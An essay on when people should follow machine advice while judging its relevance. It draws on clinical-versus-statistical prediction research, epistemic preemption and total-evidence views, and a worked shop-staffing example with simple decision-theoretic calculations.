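# Whether to follow machine advice while still judging its relevance

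## What it means to rely on advice and to judge its relevance

Machine advice is a prediction or recommendation that software produces for a person who then makes the decision. Judges get scores for the risk that a defendant will miss trial, doctors get readings of scans, child-welfare workers get risk scores for families reported to a hotline, and shop managers get staffing rosters. In some narrow tasks the software errs less often than the people it advises, so they have good reason to follow it. They still have to decide whether the advice is relevant to the case they are deciding. Philosophers, statisticians and researchers in human–computer interaction disagree about how far a person should follow machine advice, and about whether anyone can follow it closely while still judging its relevance.

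An invented example helps distinguish the terms. A shop manager has to staff Saturday's shift, and a program forecasts 300 customers and recommends four staff. Each person can serve about ten customers an hour over an eight-hour day, so four people can serve about 320 customers and three only about 240. Commercial scheduling systems are more elaborate, but this example needs only two steps, a forecast and then a roster.

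### Reliance, deference and override

Reliance is the act of adopting machine advice. Eckhardt, Kühl and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of AI Reliance*, distinguish it from trust, which is an attitude. Their example is a judge who uses COMPAS, a system that classifies a defendant's risk of reoffending. The judge may distrust COMPAS after a bad experience and still base a sentence on its score, because there is no alternative or because using the score relieves the judge of some responsibility. Similarly, the manager may grumble about the program and still roster the four people it recommends every week. But agreement alone does not show reliance. If she had already planned to roster four, the roster does not show that the program made any difference. For this reason, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, define reliance only over cases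 in which the person's own answer differs from the machine's.

Deferring to advice is narrower than adopting it. A person defers when she adopts advice because of its source, without settling the matter by her own reasoning. Suppose a program advises a manager to roster four people for 300 customers. If she divides 300 by the number of customers each person can serve and gets four herself, she adopts the advice without deferring to it. If she rosters four because the program is usually right, she defers. Such deference is not odd, and *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) compares it with a patient accepting a diagnosis from a doctor whose expertise the patient recognises.

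An override, a decision that departs from the machine's recommendation, can come from thought or from habit. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity* (2024) sorts people by what they would do under each recommendation they might receive. Those who would decide the same way regardless are ignoring the machine, and those who would always do the opposite are defying it. A manager who rosters five people every Saturday is ignoring the program, but in the weeks when it recommends five, her record shows perfect agreement. We can tell whether she uses the advice only if we know what she would have done had it been different.

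### Advice about what is true and advice about what to do

The advice to roster four staff does not follow from a forecast of 300 customers alone. Someone also has to work out how bad it would be to have too few staff and how bad to have too many. In *Prediction, Judgment and Complexity*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018) call this working out of payoffs "judgment", and treat recent progress in AI as an improvement in prediction only.

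The right number of staff depends on the payoffs as well as the forecast. Suppose the forecast gives a 30% chance that more than 320 people turn up, which is too many for four staff, and a fifth person costs £100 for the day. If a short-staffed Saturday loses the shop £250, the expected loss from rostering four is 0.3 × £250 = £75, and the fifth person is not worth the wage. If it loses the shop £400, the expected loss is £120, and the fifth person is worth the wage, although the forecast has not changed. A program that prints only "four" relies on an assumption about this loss, and the manager may never learn what it is. *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a companion paper by the same three economists, places human judgment where nobody can write the objective down as code. Much of what a manager knows about her own shop is probably of this kind.

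Lange's account of deference concerns systems that serve as sources of information, and he sets aside those built for practical problem-solving. An argument for believing a forecast is therefore not yet an argument for obeying a recommendation. Recommendations also put a different kind of pressure on their recipients. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (2022) models cases in which a person has something to lose merely by departing from the advice: a judge is reluctant to overrule a recommendation to jail, and a doctor fears the consequences of not testing a patient whom the software has marked as high-risk. In the model, people respond to such advice more than the information in it warrants. A manager who rosters five people despite an instruction to roster four may have to justify the decision, whereas rostering five against a forecast is only a disagreement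 about numbers.

### Good and bad advice, adopted and rejected

Advice can be good or bad, and the person can adopt or reject it. Liao's *Facilitating Appropriate Reliance on AI* lays out the four combinations in a table of this form.

| | The person adopts the advice | The person rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Good advice** | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
| **Bad advice** | Overreliance | Appropriate rejection |

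Overreliance is adopting machine advice one should have rejected, and underreliance is rejecting advice one should have adopted. Two tendencies make these errors more likely. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) describes automation bias as a tendency to go along with a system because one believes it superior. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) describes algorithm aversion as a tendency to ignore accurate recommendations or avoid the system altogether.

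The main difficulty with the table is deciding what counts as "good" advice. Much research counts advice as good if it turned out to be correct. Guo and colleagues object that this leads to contradictions. When a person with a machine does better than the person alone but worse than the machine alone, the person seems to follow the machine too little. Yet when researchers sort the same decisions by outcome, they often find that most of the loss comes from accepting wrong advice, which counts as overreliance in the table. The contradiction arises because sorting by outcome uses hindsight. If a machine is right four times in five and nobody can tell in advance which advice is wrong, a sensible person will accept some wrong advice. Guo and colleagues therefore compare people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information, and they weight mistakes by the loss they cause. By that standard,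 a manager who rosters four and meets an unforeseeable crowd was unlucky and did not overrely. This seems the better reading of "should have rejected", and the two definitions above depend on it.

To decide whether to rely on advice, one has to say what the advice is supposed to be good at. In Liao's simple model of the choice, *P*<sub>m</sub> is the person's estimate of the chance that the machine is correct, *P*<sub>h</sub> is her estimate of the chance that she is, *R* is the reward for a correct decision and *L* is the loss from a wrong one. The expected value of relying is *P*<sub>m</sub>*R* − (1 − *P*<sub>m</sub>)*L*, and the expected value of not relying has the same form with *P*<sub>h</sub> in place of *P*<sub>m</sub>. The difference is (*P*<sub>m</sub> − *P*<sub>h</sub>)(*R* + *L*), so she should rely whenever she thinks the machine is more likely to be correct than she is. But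 the comparison makes sense only if "correct" means the same thing for both of them and both are pursuing the same rewards. Liao also asks in what way advice from language models is good, and to whom. An applicant wants a persuasive cover letter, the employer wants a truthful one and rival applicants want a fair contest. Ibrahim and colleagues add that life choices and ethical judgements have no clear benchmark for a correct answer.

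### Three questions about relevance

Relevance is the part of good advice that a machine's accuracy score does not measure. To judge it, I ask whether the advice answers the question I am deciding (target), fits this case (case) and serves what I want (aim). Coston, Kawakami and colleagues (2022), in *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, draw similar distinctions between target misalignment, population misalignment and value alignment for the designers of such tools.

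The **target** is the quantity that designers built the machine to predict or optimise. Suppose the program predicts sales and works out how many people the tills need. Its forecast is exactly right, but the manager must also keep one person beside the goods lift all day for safety, and that person cannot serve. She therefore needs five people, one more than the program recommends. The program's answer is correct for the tills, but her question was how many people the whole shop needs.

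Similar mismatches occur in systems with much higher stakes than a shop roster. Coston and colleagues point out that tools for pre-trial release often predict re-arrest because nobody can observe all crime. Where police arrest some groups more readily than others for similar conduct, a model that predicts arrests accurately may still predict crime poorly. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (Zhang and Coston, 2026) describes a widely used healthcare algorithm that predicted spending as a stand-in for need. Its cost predictions appeared well calibrated for both Black and White patients, but Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same risk score.

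A subtler mismatch arises because past decisions shape the records from which a machine learns. A child-welfare worker who screens a hotline call wants to know what will happen to the child if she takes no action. This is E[*Y*(0) | *X*], the expected outcome without intervention, given the known facts *X*. A model trained on all past cases estimates E[*Y* | *X*], the expected outcome under whatever the agency used to do, which for many children included an investigation and help for the family. From one set of real records, in which callers reported 25% of the children again, Zhang and Coston estimate that the figure would have been about 30% had workers screened out every call and about 20% had they screened in every call. A model could reproduce the 25% and still understate the risk the worker is asking about. Worse, it would tend to rate as safe the families whom help had made safe. Similarly,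 if customers walked out of long queues at the shop on Saturdays with only three staff, the sales records from those days understate how many people wanted to buy.

Zhang and Coston then tested whether language models account for this problem when an analyst asks them to build a predictor. When the request gave no hint of the problem, none of the six models they ran in August 2026 addressed it in the child-welfare or healthcare tasks. Five newer models addressed it in 23% of child-welfare responses and 2% of healthcare responses. In a further 57% of child-welfare responses, the newer models' explanation mentioned the problem but their code did not correct for it. The newer models were close to perfect when the request plainly described how the decision affects the outcome, so the main weakness was the lack of that description. Analysts may not provide one, however. Zhang and Coston cite a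 randomised study at Anthropic in which 92% of expert analysts chose the outcome measure that their AI agent had been randomly assigned to favour.

**Case.** Now suppose the target is right, but the council has closed the street for Saturday. The program has no access to the notice on the lamp post, so it forecasts 300 customers, and 50 come. The notice is outside information, meaning a relevant fact that the person has and the machine did not use. Researchers call the situation a broken-leg case when such a fact is rare and decisive and makes the prediction wrong. The name comes from the psychologist Paul Meehl's example of a formula that predicts a man will go to the cinema when he has just broken his leg. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (2025) describes a clinician who knows about the leg and lowers the probability to near zero.

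A program can have an excellent average and still give useless advice on a particular day. If this one misses by 15 customers on 49 ordinary Saturdays and by 250 on the Saturday of the closure, its average error over the 50 weeks rises only from 15 to about 20.

Advice can also fail to fit because a whole class of cases lies outside the machine's validated domain, the range of cases on which someone has tested its accuracy. Coston and colleagues mention a lender that applies a model of loan default, built on its customers in one country, to a new market in another. They concede that some mismatch is nearly always present, since the data come from the past and the prediction concerns the future. It is therefore more useful to ask how large the mismatch is than whether one exists, since a manager who looks for something unusual about a given Saturday will always find it.

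Suppose the street is open and the lift is covered. The program recommends four people because that is the cheapest crew that can handle the forecast demand, and its designers set it to minimise wages. The manager wants low wages too, but she also wants stable shifts, so that the same five people can count on their Saturdays and do not leave. Following the program means sending one of them home this week and calling her back whenever the forecast rises above 320. Even if every number in the advice is right, the advice does not serve the manager's aim.

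The line between target and aim is not sharp. Coston and colleagues treat it as a problem of target when a tool predicts one outcome but the decision-maker cares about several, such as immediate danger to a child and long-term neglect. Their protocol helps to draw the line by having designers consider what they would ask an oracle that could answer any question about the future. Even perfect sales forecasts would give the manager no information about the goods lift, which is a failure of target. An oracle that foresaw every consequence of every roster would remove all failures of target and case, but the manager would still have to choose between a cheaper week and a steadier one. That choice is about aims, and it may not be hers alone. If the shop's owner bought the program to cut wages, a manager who overrides it to keep shifts stable has replaced the owner's aim with her own.

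Judgments of relevance can also be wrong. If the council closed the street for a market, the shop could see 500 customers instead of 50, and a manager who sent staff home because of the notice would do worse than the program. She has to predict the effect of the closure as well as know about it, and the program tends to predict better than she does.

### Four answers

One answer is that the manager should follow whichever adviser, the program or herself, has erred less over many comparable decisions. A second is that she should weigh the advice with everything else, so that the program's "four" counts as one reason, perhaps a strong one, beside the lift, the street and the staff. A third is that she should defer by default but check that the advice applies, rostering four unless she can name a reason of a stated kind for thinking the program unreliable or unsuited to the case. The fourth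 is that she and the owner should agree, before any particular Saturday, which choices the program makes, which she makes, and who is responsible for the result.

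## The case for following whichever adviser has the better record

The idea that people should follow whichever adviser has erred less predates modern computing. In 1954 Paul Meehl, the psychologist behind the broken-leg example, published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, a book about forecasting what particular people will do, such as whether a prisoner will break parole or a student will pass. Meehl compared two ways of turning facts about a person into a forecast. In clinical prediction, an expert weighs the facts and makes a judgment. In statistical prediction, a fixed rule based on the outcomes of past cases combines the facts the same way every time. The comparison concerns only how the facts are combined, so the facts themselves can come from people. For example, a psychiatrist's impression of a patient can be one of the numbers that go into the rule.

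### Parole scores and the studies that followed

The earliest comparison Meehl found concerned parole in Illinois. In the 1920s the sociologist Ernest Burgess scored each prisoner on 21 facts, such as his age, his offence and whether he had held a job, giving one point for each fact in the man's favour. In *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, Benjamin Recht reports that only one of the 68 men with at least 16 points committed another crime, while 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five points did. Burgess also had the opinions of prison psychiatrists. When they expected a man to keep to his parole, one psychiatrist was right 85% of the time and another 80%. When they expected a violation, they were right 30% and 51% of the time. With a pass mark of ten points, Burgess's tally was right for 86% of the men who passed and 51% of those who failed.

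Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, report that the study had 3,000 parolees and three psychiatrists, where Recht has 1,000 and two. They attribute the smaller number of parolees to an error in Meehl's book. They also judge the psychiatrists slightly better than the tally at predicting success and much worse at predicting failure. The tally did not win easily on every measure in either account. But the psychiatrists made no prediction for a sizeable share of the men, while the tally made one for everyone, including the hard cases.

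Experts did not predict better than a statistical rule even when they had more information. In a 1943 study by Sarbin, college counsellors predicted the grades of first-year students. They had personality and interest tests, an eight-page form from each student and an interview. A statistical equation used only an aptitude score and the student's high-school record. The two methods did about equally well for women, and the equation did better for men. By 1954 there were about 20 such comparisons. After correcting one that Meehl had scored for the experts, Grove and Meehl report that the statistical method equalled or beat the experts in all of them.

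Two later reviews gathered the studies that followed. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) found that fixed rules were about 10% more accurate on average and substantially better in 33% to 47% of studies, depending on the analysis. The review covered 136 studies of subjects as varied as medical diagnosis, business failure and success in military training. Grove and Meehl had already published a count from it, in which they treated a result as decisive if the gap was at least as large as that between 50% and 60% right. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (Ægisdóttir, White and colleagues, 2006) reviewed 67 studies of predictions by mental health practitioners. Recht gives the split for the 48 comparisons in its strictest sample.

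| | Rule better | About equal | Expert better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grove and Meehl, 136 studies | 64 | 64 | 8 |
| Ægisdóttir and colleagues, 48 comparisons | 52% | 38% | 10% |

The rule never used more information than the experts had in Grove and Meehl's studies, and in most of them the experts had every fact the rule used and others besides, so an advantage in information does not explain these results. The eight studies that favoured experts had no subject or profession in common, so they do not identify a field in which experts should ignore the rule. Experience and professional training also made little difference.

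In roughly half of Grove and Meehl's studies, the experts did about as well as the rule, so the evidence shows that fixed rules are seldom worse than experts and often better. When the two tie, Grove and Meehl favor the cheaper method. Meehl once estimated that reaching a decision in a case conference at the Veterans Administration cost at least 12 times as much as having a clerk apply a formula under supervision. Similarly, if an hour's thought about the roster adds no accuracy, the shop manager could spend the hour on something else.

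These studies compare a rule with a person working alone, whereas the manager sees the program's answer before she decides. *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) describes a few experiments closer to her situation. In one, people had to say which of two baseball players had won an annual award. The experimenters told them, correctly, that the player whose team finished higher won 70% of the time. Always following this rule would have given 14 right answers, and the participants averaged fewer. Those who knew a lot about baseball did worse than those who knew little, apparently because they used the rule less often. An earlier experiment found much the same with experts who had a simple rule for telling psychosis from neurosis. Dawes and colleagues admit that researchers have tried this in only a few settings, so these experiments are weaker evidence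 than the many comparisons between experts and rules.

### Why a fixed rule is hard to beat

Recht argues that statistical rules are superior almost by definition once people agree to judge predictions by their average score. Suppose an adviser sees data *x* for each of *N* cases and makes a prediction *p*. The outcome *y* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A scoring function *S*(*p*, *y*), agreed in advance, gives the penalty for predicting *p* when the outcome is *y*. The adviser with the lowest average penalty wins.

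Now sort the cases into groups with identical files. Under Meehl's rules, all the cases in a group must get the same prediction, because the adviser has no data that would tell them apart. Let *n*<sub>x</sub> be the number of cases in a group, *p*<sub>x</sub> the prediction for it and *q*<sub>x</sub> the share of its cases in which the event happens. The average penalty is then

*S*<sub>avg</sub> = Σ<sub>x</sub> (*n*<sub>x</sub>/*N*) [*q*<sub>x</sub> *S*(*p*<sub>x</sub>, 1) + (1 − *q*<sub>x</sub>) *S*(*p*<sub>x</sub>, 0)].

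Each bracket concerns a single group, so we can find the best prediction for each group separately. The only fact about the group's members in the bracket is their outcome rate, *q*<sub>x</sub>. So once the scoring function is fixed, the best prediction depends only on that rate.

The Brier score, which is the squared error (*p* − *y*)², makes the cost of departing from the rate easy to see. Under this score the bracket becomes

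*q*(*p* − 1)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)².

The first term is uncertainty that the data in the file cannot remove. The second is the extra penalty for predicting anything other than the rate, so inconsistency makes even an unbiased adviser less accurate. If the event happens in 80% of cases, an adviser who always says 0.8 scores 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. An adviser who wavers at random between 0.7 and 0.9 is right on average but is off by 0.1 every time, and scores 0.16 + 0.01 = 0.17.

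This result depends on the wavering being random. Suppose the adviser says 0.9 for half the cases and 0.7 for the other half, and the event happens in 90% of the first half and 70% of the second. Her score is the average of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, which is 0.15, so she beats the rule. She can do this only with information that is missing from the rule's data. Treating similar cases differently therefore improves an expert's score if she is picking up a real difference between them, and worsens it otherwise.

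A 1970 study by Lewis Goldberg suggests that much of the variation in experts' judgments is noise. Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to diagnose patients as psychotic or neurotic from a personality test, then fitted a formula to each clinician's diagnoses to imitate them. The formulas predicted the patients' actual diagnoses better than the clinicians did. Grove and Meehl say this was true of all 29 clinicians, while the philosophers Bishop and Trout put the number at 26 in their chapter *The Amazing Success of Statistical Prediction Rules*. A formula of this kind contains no knowledge that the clinician lacks, but it applies the clinician's habits the same way every time.

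Bishop and Trout point out that formulas with random weights also beat experts, provided that each fact counts in the right direction. Inconsistency in applying a good method therefore doesn't fully explain why experts do worse. Bishop and Trout attribute the result to the "flat maximum" principle. When an outcome is hard to predict and the useful facts overlap, as school grades and test scores do, almost any sensible weighting gives nearly the same forecasts. Fine judgment about the weights then adds very little, and most of the accuracy comes from choosing relevant facts and adding them up consistently.

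Recht's derivation proves that some rule is at least as good as any expert who has the same data, but it doesn't show that any particular rule is good. Nobody knows *q*<sub>x</sub> until the outcomes are in, so a real rule has to estimate it from past cases. Burgess had 3,000 men, too few to count the outcomes for each kind of file, because 21 yes-or-no facts allow 2<sup>21</sup>, or about two million, possible files. He instead added up points, which reduced the files to 22 possible totals but treated different men with the same total as alike. The empirical studies showed that rules as crude as his are often good enough.

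### Letting the verdict replace one's own reasons

Philosophers have defended a similar policy for human authorities. Under preemption, a view associated with Joseph Raz and Linda Zagzebski, an authority's verdict replaces your own reasons instead of being added to them. Lange formulates a version for AI, in which a system's output should replace the user's own reasons for or against a claim when the user recognises the system as an authority in that domain. The main support for preemption is the track-record argument. If an adviser reliably does better than you, you are most likely to be right if you adopt its view, and doing anything less, such as balancing its view against your own evidence, risks making you less accurate.

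Suppose the shop's program is right in 80 of every 100 yes-or-no decisions and the manager, working alone, is right in 70. If their errors are unrelated, they disagree in 38 decisions, and the program is right in 24 of these and the manager in 14. If she always follows the program, she gets 80 right. If she overrules it in half of the disagreements, chosen at random, she loses 12 right answers and gains 7, which leaves her with 75. If their errors were related, the number of disagreements would change, but the program would still be right in ten more of them than she is, because it is right in ten more decisions overall. Following the program only some of the time therefore makes her less accurate than always following it, unless she can pick out the disagreements in which she is right.

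Grove and Meehl answer people who say they use both methods by pointing out that the two can disagree. If an equation predicts that an applicant will do well in dental school and the admissions committee predicts that he will do badly, the committee cannot both admit and reject him. It has to follow one forecast, and it should want to know which kind has been right more often. This reasoning applies most clearly to decisions with two options. When the answer is a number, such as how many customers will come, the average of two estimates can be closer to the truth than either.

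Under preemption, the manager judges relevance when she chooses her adviser. Lange's definition covers only an authority she recognises in a particular domain, so she has to decide whether Saturdays at her shop belong to the domain the program's record covers. If she decides they do, a feeling that this Saturday is different is no reason to depart from the advice. Meehl asked experts who claimed such a feeling how often they had been right when they had it, and he concluded that "always the actuary will have the final word". Lange himself rejects preemption, partly because an authority may have missed something the user knows.

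A more basic objection is that averages do not apply to individuals. The psychologist Gordon Allport argued in 1942 that even if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, a particular delinquent does not have an 80% chance of reoffending, since his own life determines what he will do. Grove and Meehl reply by imagining a dictator who forces you to play Russian roulette once and lets you choose between a revolver with one live round in six chambers and a revolver with five. You will either live or die, but nobody would say that the choice of revolver does not matter. When we cannot know what will happen in a single case, the rate in similar cases is the best guide we have.

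The reply leaves open which cases count as similar. Grove and Meehl treat this as a real problem and illustrate it with Meehl's own chance of dying within a year. Starting from the rate for White men aged 75, adding his damaged heart valve raises the figure, and adding his daily five-mile walk lowers it. Each figure is a correct rate for its group. Narrower groups fit the person better but contain fewer past cases, so their rates are less reliable. A rule's designers have to choose the group, and the rule's track record reflects their choice.

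### What the result needs, and what language models change

The strongest results come from comparisons in which experts and statistical methods have the same data. Dawes and colleagues report that these uniformly favour the statistical method. The exceptions they discuss come from studies in which the experts knew more. In one, an intensive-care doctor who had examined the patients predicted their outcomes better than a scoring system did. A later version of the system did better than doctors' judgments. This fits Dawes and colleagues' advice to put whatever experts find useful into the model, although a manager who has to decide on Saturday cannot wait for a new version.

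Language models loosen this condition because they can read records that older rules could not use. Meehl observed in 1986 that computers could barely recognise printed characters, whereas Recht notes that language models can now process detailed health records. Grove and Meehl had argued that people could code anything in a document for a formula, including nurses' notes and witnesses' adjectives, but somebody had to do the coding. Now that this is no longer necessary, it is harder for an expert to claim an advantage merely because she has read the whole file. She still has the advantage of knowing things that nobody has recorded, such as a closure notice on a lamp post.

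However, being able to read a file does not give a language model a track record. Grove and Meehl distinguish mechanical procedures, which follow fixed steps, from actuarial ones, which rest on counts of past outcomes, and they warn that a computer-printed interpretation of a test need not be a statistical prediction. The same applies to a language model's opinion about a patient until someone has compared many such opinions with what happened. Language models can also bring back the inconsistency that fixed rules removed. Lange cites work from 2023 in which the models' answers to multiple-choice questions varied with the order of the options. A model that gives 0.7 or 0.9 for the same file, depending on how the user arranges the question, loses accuracy just as an inconsistent clinician does.

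Meehl also limited his claim to questions with a few possible outcomes, and thought that open-ended questions needed clinical expertise. Language models can now write a treatment plan or a whole roster, but such answers are still harder to score than a choice among a few outcomes. The derivation needs many comparable cases and the rate of some agreed event, and a plan written once for one patient provides neither. One could score the model on a narrower question, such as whether patients are back in hospital within a month, but then its record would cover only that question.

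Finally, following the better record assumes that the future will resemble the past. Recht warns that statistical rules can lose accuracy quickly, and that some medical risk assessments stay unchanged for decades although they become ineffective within years. Grove and Meehl argue that change also misleads experts, whose sense of the odds comes from their own past cases. Dawes and colleagues add that statisticians can update a model systematically from its errors, whereas many clinicians never find out how their predictions turned out. Bishop and Trout discuss a score for the risk of violent reoffending that researchers developed on Canadian psychiatric patients. They imagine someone who has to judge offenders in India and has no time to test the score there. They think this person should ask whether the score would do better in India than unaided judgment, which has no tested record there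 either.

This is a good answer to someone who trusts her own judgment merely because the rule is being applied to a new kind of case. But it shows only that the rule is the better choice of the two, and it may still be a poor one. Language models do little to help with this, and they add a complication. A supplier can replace the model behind a product, and the old version's record does not automatically carry over to the new one.

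Keeping a record can also take a long time. Grove and Meehl suggest that a clinic could check a formula by tallying its hits and misses over a few hundred cases. This is easy for a clinic, but a manager who tests her program only on Saturdays would need almost four years to collect 200 cases. She will usually have to rely on its record in other shops. Grove and Meehl think this is reasonable when the rule's advantage is large. If a formula has been 20% more accurate than experts in several places, they argue, a loss of 10% in a new clinic is unlikely to make it no better than the local staff. The argument is much weaker when the advantage is small, and they counted as many ties as clear wins.

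### Does the choice of score choose the winner?

Recht attacks the condition that people score predictions by averages, although his own derivation depends on it. He says the game is rigged because once everyone agrees to judge advisers by their average score, the best method has to be a statistical one. He calls this "metrical determinism", meaning that the choice of metric determines the best action. But doctors and judges often consider benefits that no tally records, and the people affected by a decision care more about their own case than about the average.

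I think the best reply is that the scoring rule does not prevent experts from winning. An expert who predicted the right rate for each group would tie with the best possible rule, and an expert who detected real differences within a group would beat it, as the adviser who scored 0.15 did. In most of Grove and Meehl's studies, the experts had extra information they could have used to do this, but they rarely succeeded. Recht's mathematics did not guarantee that trained psychiatrists would struggle against a tally of 21 points.

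It is also unclear what could replace averages as a test of advisers. Recht himself asks how else one could compare two decision-makers except by their body of work. Grove and Meehl describe a patient who asks how often an operation succeeds, and whose doctor replies that she is unique and should not care about statistics. She would be right to be dissatisfied, because caring about her own case is a reason to want the adviser who is most often right about people like her.

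But the objection does succeed against any claim that the best record settles what to do. Someone still has to decide which outcomes to count and how bad each error is, as the manager does when she weighs a fifth wage against a short-staffed Saturday. Two parole boards could accept a rule's estimate that a man has a 30% chance of breaking parole and still disagree about releasing him, because one thinks a mistaken release is much worse than a mistaken detention. Burgess hoped his tally would make parole more liberal and less political, but he could not learn from any hit rate whether those were the right aims.

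## The case for weighing the advice with everything else

Under the total evidence view, a manager weighs the program's forecast of Saturday's customers together with her own estimate and whatever else she knows. If she instead followed the adviser with the better record, she would stop using her own estimate once she had chosen the program. The philosophers Jennifer Lackey, Christoph Jäger and Katherine Dormandy have defended the total evidence view for human experts, and Lange extends it to AI systems. He adds conditions under which a user should not defer, so his position is close to deferring by default.

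### Three objections to preemption

Much of the support for the total evidence view comes from objections to preemption, the view that an authority's verdict replaces one's own reasons. The simplest objection is that a non-expert who defers may set aside something the expert has overlooked, and so make a worse decision. Lange thinks opaque machines make such uncritical deference more likely. When a system has an excellent record and nobody can see its reasoning, users tend to assume that it has already taken their reasons into account. A manager can ask a colleague whether his forecast of 300 customers accounts for the street closure, but she may just assume that a program's forecast does.

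Defenders of preemption can accept this and narrow their view. In *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior*, Hexsel defends a version that builds on work by Jan Constantin and Thomas Grundmann. In this version, a layperson who learns how confident an expert is in a claim should adopt the same confidence. She should give no weight to her own evidence from the expert's field unless she has reason to think the expert ignored it. The manager has good reason to think the program ignored a notice on a lamp post, so she may use it, but she may not use her impression that Saturdays have been busy lately, because the program has the sales records.

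Lackey also objects that preemption can keep people trusting a bad authority. Someone who has learned to trust a corrupt leader must rely on her own reasons to discover that he is corrupt, but preemption requires her to set those reasons aside. Lange argues that people reveal their unreliability through incoherence or obvious bias, whereas machines show few such signs. Some systems also choose what their users read, and so influence the evidence users would need to check those systems.

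Lackey's hardest case is a doctor who abuses a patient while telling her that the procedure is standard. Hexsel replies that the doctor is lying, so the patient has not learned what he believes, and preemption does not require her to accept what he says. His conduct has already given her ample reason to doubt him. This reply is less helpful when the advice comes from a machine. If the shop's owner has set the program to forecast low to save on wages, the printed number is not the program's best estimate either, but the manager could not tell this from the number.

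The remaining objection is that a person who replaces her reasons with a verdict loses her grounds for the belief. A human expert can usually supply new grounds by explaining the verdict. Lange gives the example of a doctor who accepts a machine's diagnosis without knowing which features most affected it. If she also gives up her own medical reasoning, only the system's track record supports her diagnosis. Hexsel's version of preemption is milder because it lets a person think about evidence that she may not use in forming her belief. The doctor could work out her own diagnosis, keep her notes to check the system later, and still act on the machine's verdict.

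Lange supports his claims about machines with arguments, not experiments, and the claims fit some machines better than others. A scan reader that prints only a label does not indicate how uncertain that label is. But many risk tools report a probability, and language models can produce reasons on request, although those reasons do not always describe how the model reached its answer.

### Whether a machine can be an authority

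Some philosophers reject preemption for machines because they think a machine is a tool and has no authority. Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024), in *Experts or Authorities?*, argue that expertise requires understanding and intellectual abilities that AI systems lack, however accurate their predictions. In their view, a person who has successfully made a system part of her own work can form a hybrid with it that can be an expert and an authority. A patient might then owe deference to a radiologist working with software, but never to the software alone. Mizrahi (2025), in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, denies authority to language models because they cannot take responsibility for their answers. A further argument comes from medicine. Doctors want to know what causes an illness, and they cannot find this out from a system that has learned only which findings occur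 together. Such a system would be a tool, like a thermometer or a blood test.

Rico Hauswald argues that artificial systems can be epistemic authorities, and Lange takes up his argument. Both hold that an authority must be reliable and better placed to know, but does not need beliefs or intentions. Some systems already do the work of expert advisers and, in narrow fields, make fewer errors than people. Users often cannot follow a system's reasoning, but patients often cannot follow a specialist's either. Critics reply that an authority must have beliefs. Lange thinks we should give up definitions that require beliefs, because it seems so clear that some systems already serve as authorities.

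This dispute does not settle how much weight the manager should give the program's forecast of 300. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, a thesis on AI systems as testifiers, argues that revising such concepts to suit AI does little to answer the important questions. A thermometer has no understanding and takes no responsibility, yet a parent who feels a child's forehead and then reads the thermometer should go almost entirely by the reading. Calling the program a tool affects who must answer for the roster, but the weight its forecast should get depends on how large its errors are and how they relate to the manager's.

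### How much weight the advice should get

As Hexsel reconstructs it, the main argument for the narrower version of preemption is that a layperson who gives her own evidence any weight knowingly moves to a worse estimate. Her confidence then differs, if only slightly, from the expert's, which she has reason to think is more accurate. Lackey suggests that she could adopt the expert's view except when she is sure it is wrong. Hexsel answers, following Grundmann, that laypeople are often sure of things that are false, sometimes because they know so little about the field.

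The answer to Lackey is good, but the argument itself has a gap. It shows that the expert's estimate is better than the layperson's, whereas the total evidence view recommends combining the two, which can be more accurate than using either alone.

Suppose the program and the manager each forecast the number of customers, and neither is too high or too low on average. Let *m* be the typical size of the machine's error, *h* the typical size of the human's (both as standard deviations) and *r* the correlation between their errors. If the machine's forecast gets weight *w* and hers gets 1 − *w*, the variance of the mixture's error is

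*w*²*m*² + (1 − *w*)²*h*² + 2*w*(1 − *w*)*rhm*.

This is smallest when

*w* = (*h*² − *rhm*) / (*h*² + *m*² − 2*rhm*).

Suppose the program is typically wrong by 15 customers and the manager by 30. In units of 15 customers, *m* = 1 and *h* = 2. If their errors are unrelated, the best weight for the program's forecast is 0.8. When it forecasts 300 and she expects 340, she should plan for 308. The error variance falls from 1, for the program alone, to 0.8, so the typical error falls from 15 customers to about 13. If she weights the two forecasts equally, the variance rises to 1.25, and she would do better to ignore her own forecast.

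| Correlation between errors | Machine's best weight | Error variance at the best weight | Error variance at equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| 0.25 | 0.875 | 0.94 | 1.50 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.75 |

At a correlation of 0.5 the manager adds nothing. In general this happens when *r* = *m*/*h*, which is the correlation we get if her forecast is the program's forecast plus random error. So preemption is right in the special case where the machine has already used everything she knows and her own reading of it adds only noise, because weighing the evidence properly then means giving her forecast no weight. Having the same evidence isn't enough to produce this case, since two doctors can misread the same scan in different ways, and combining their estimates may still be more accurate than using the better one alone. Hexsel also limits his defence to laypeople who know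 far less than the authority, which includes a patient with a symptom checker but excludes most radiologists and experienced managers.

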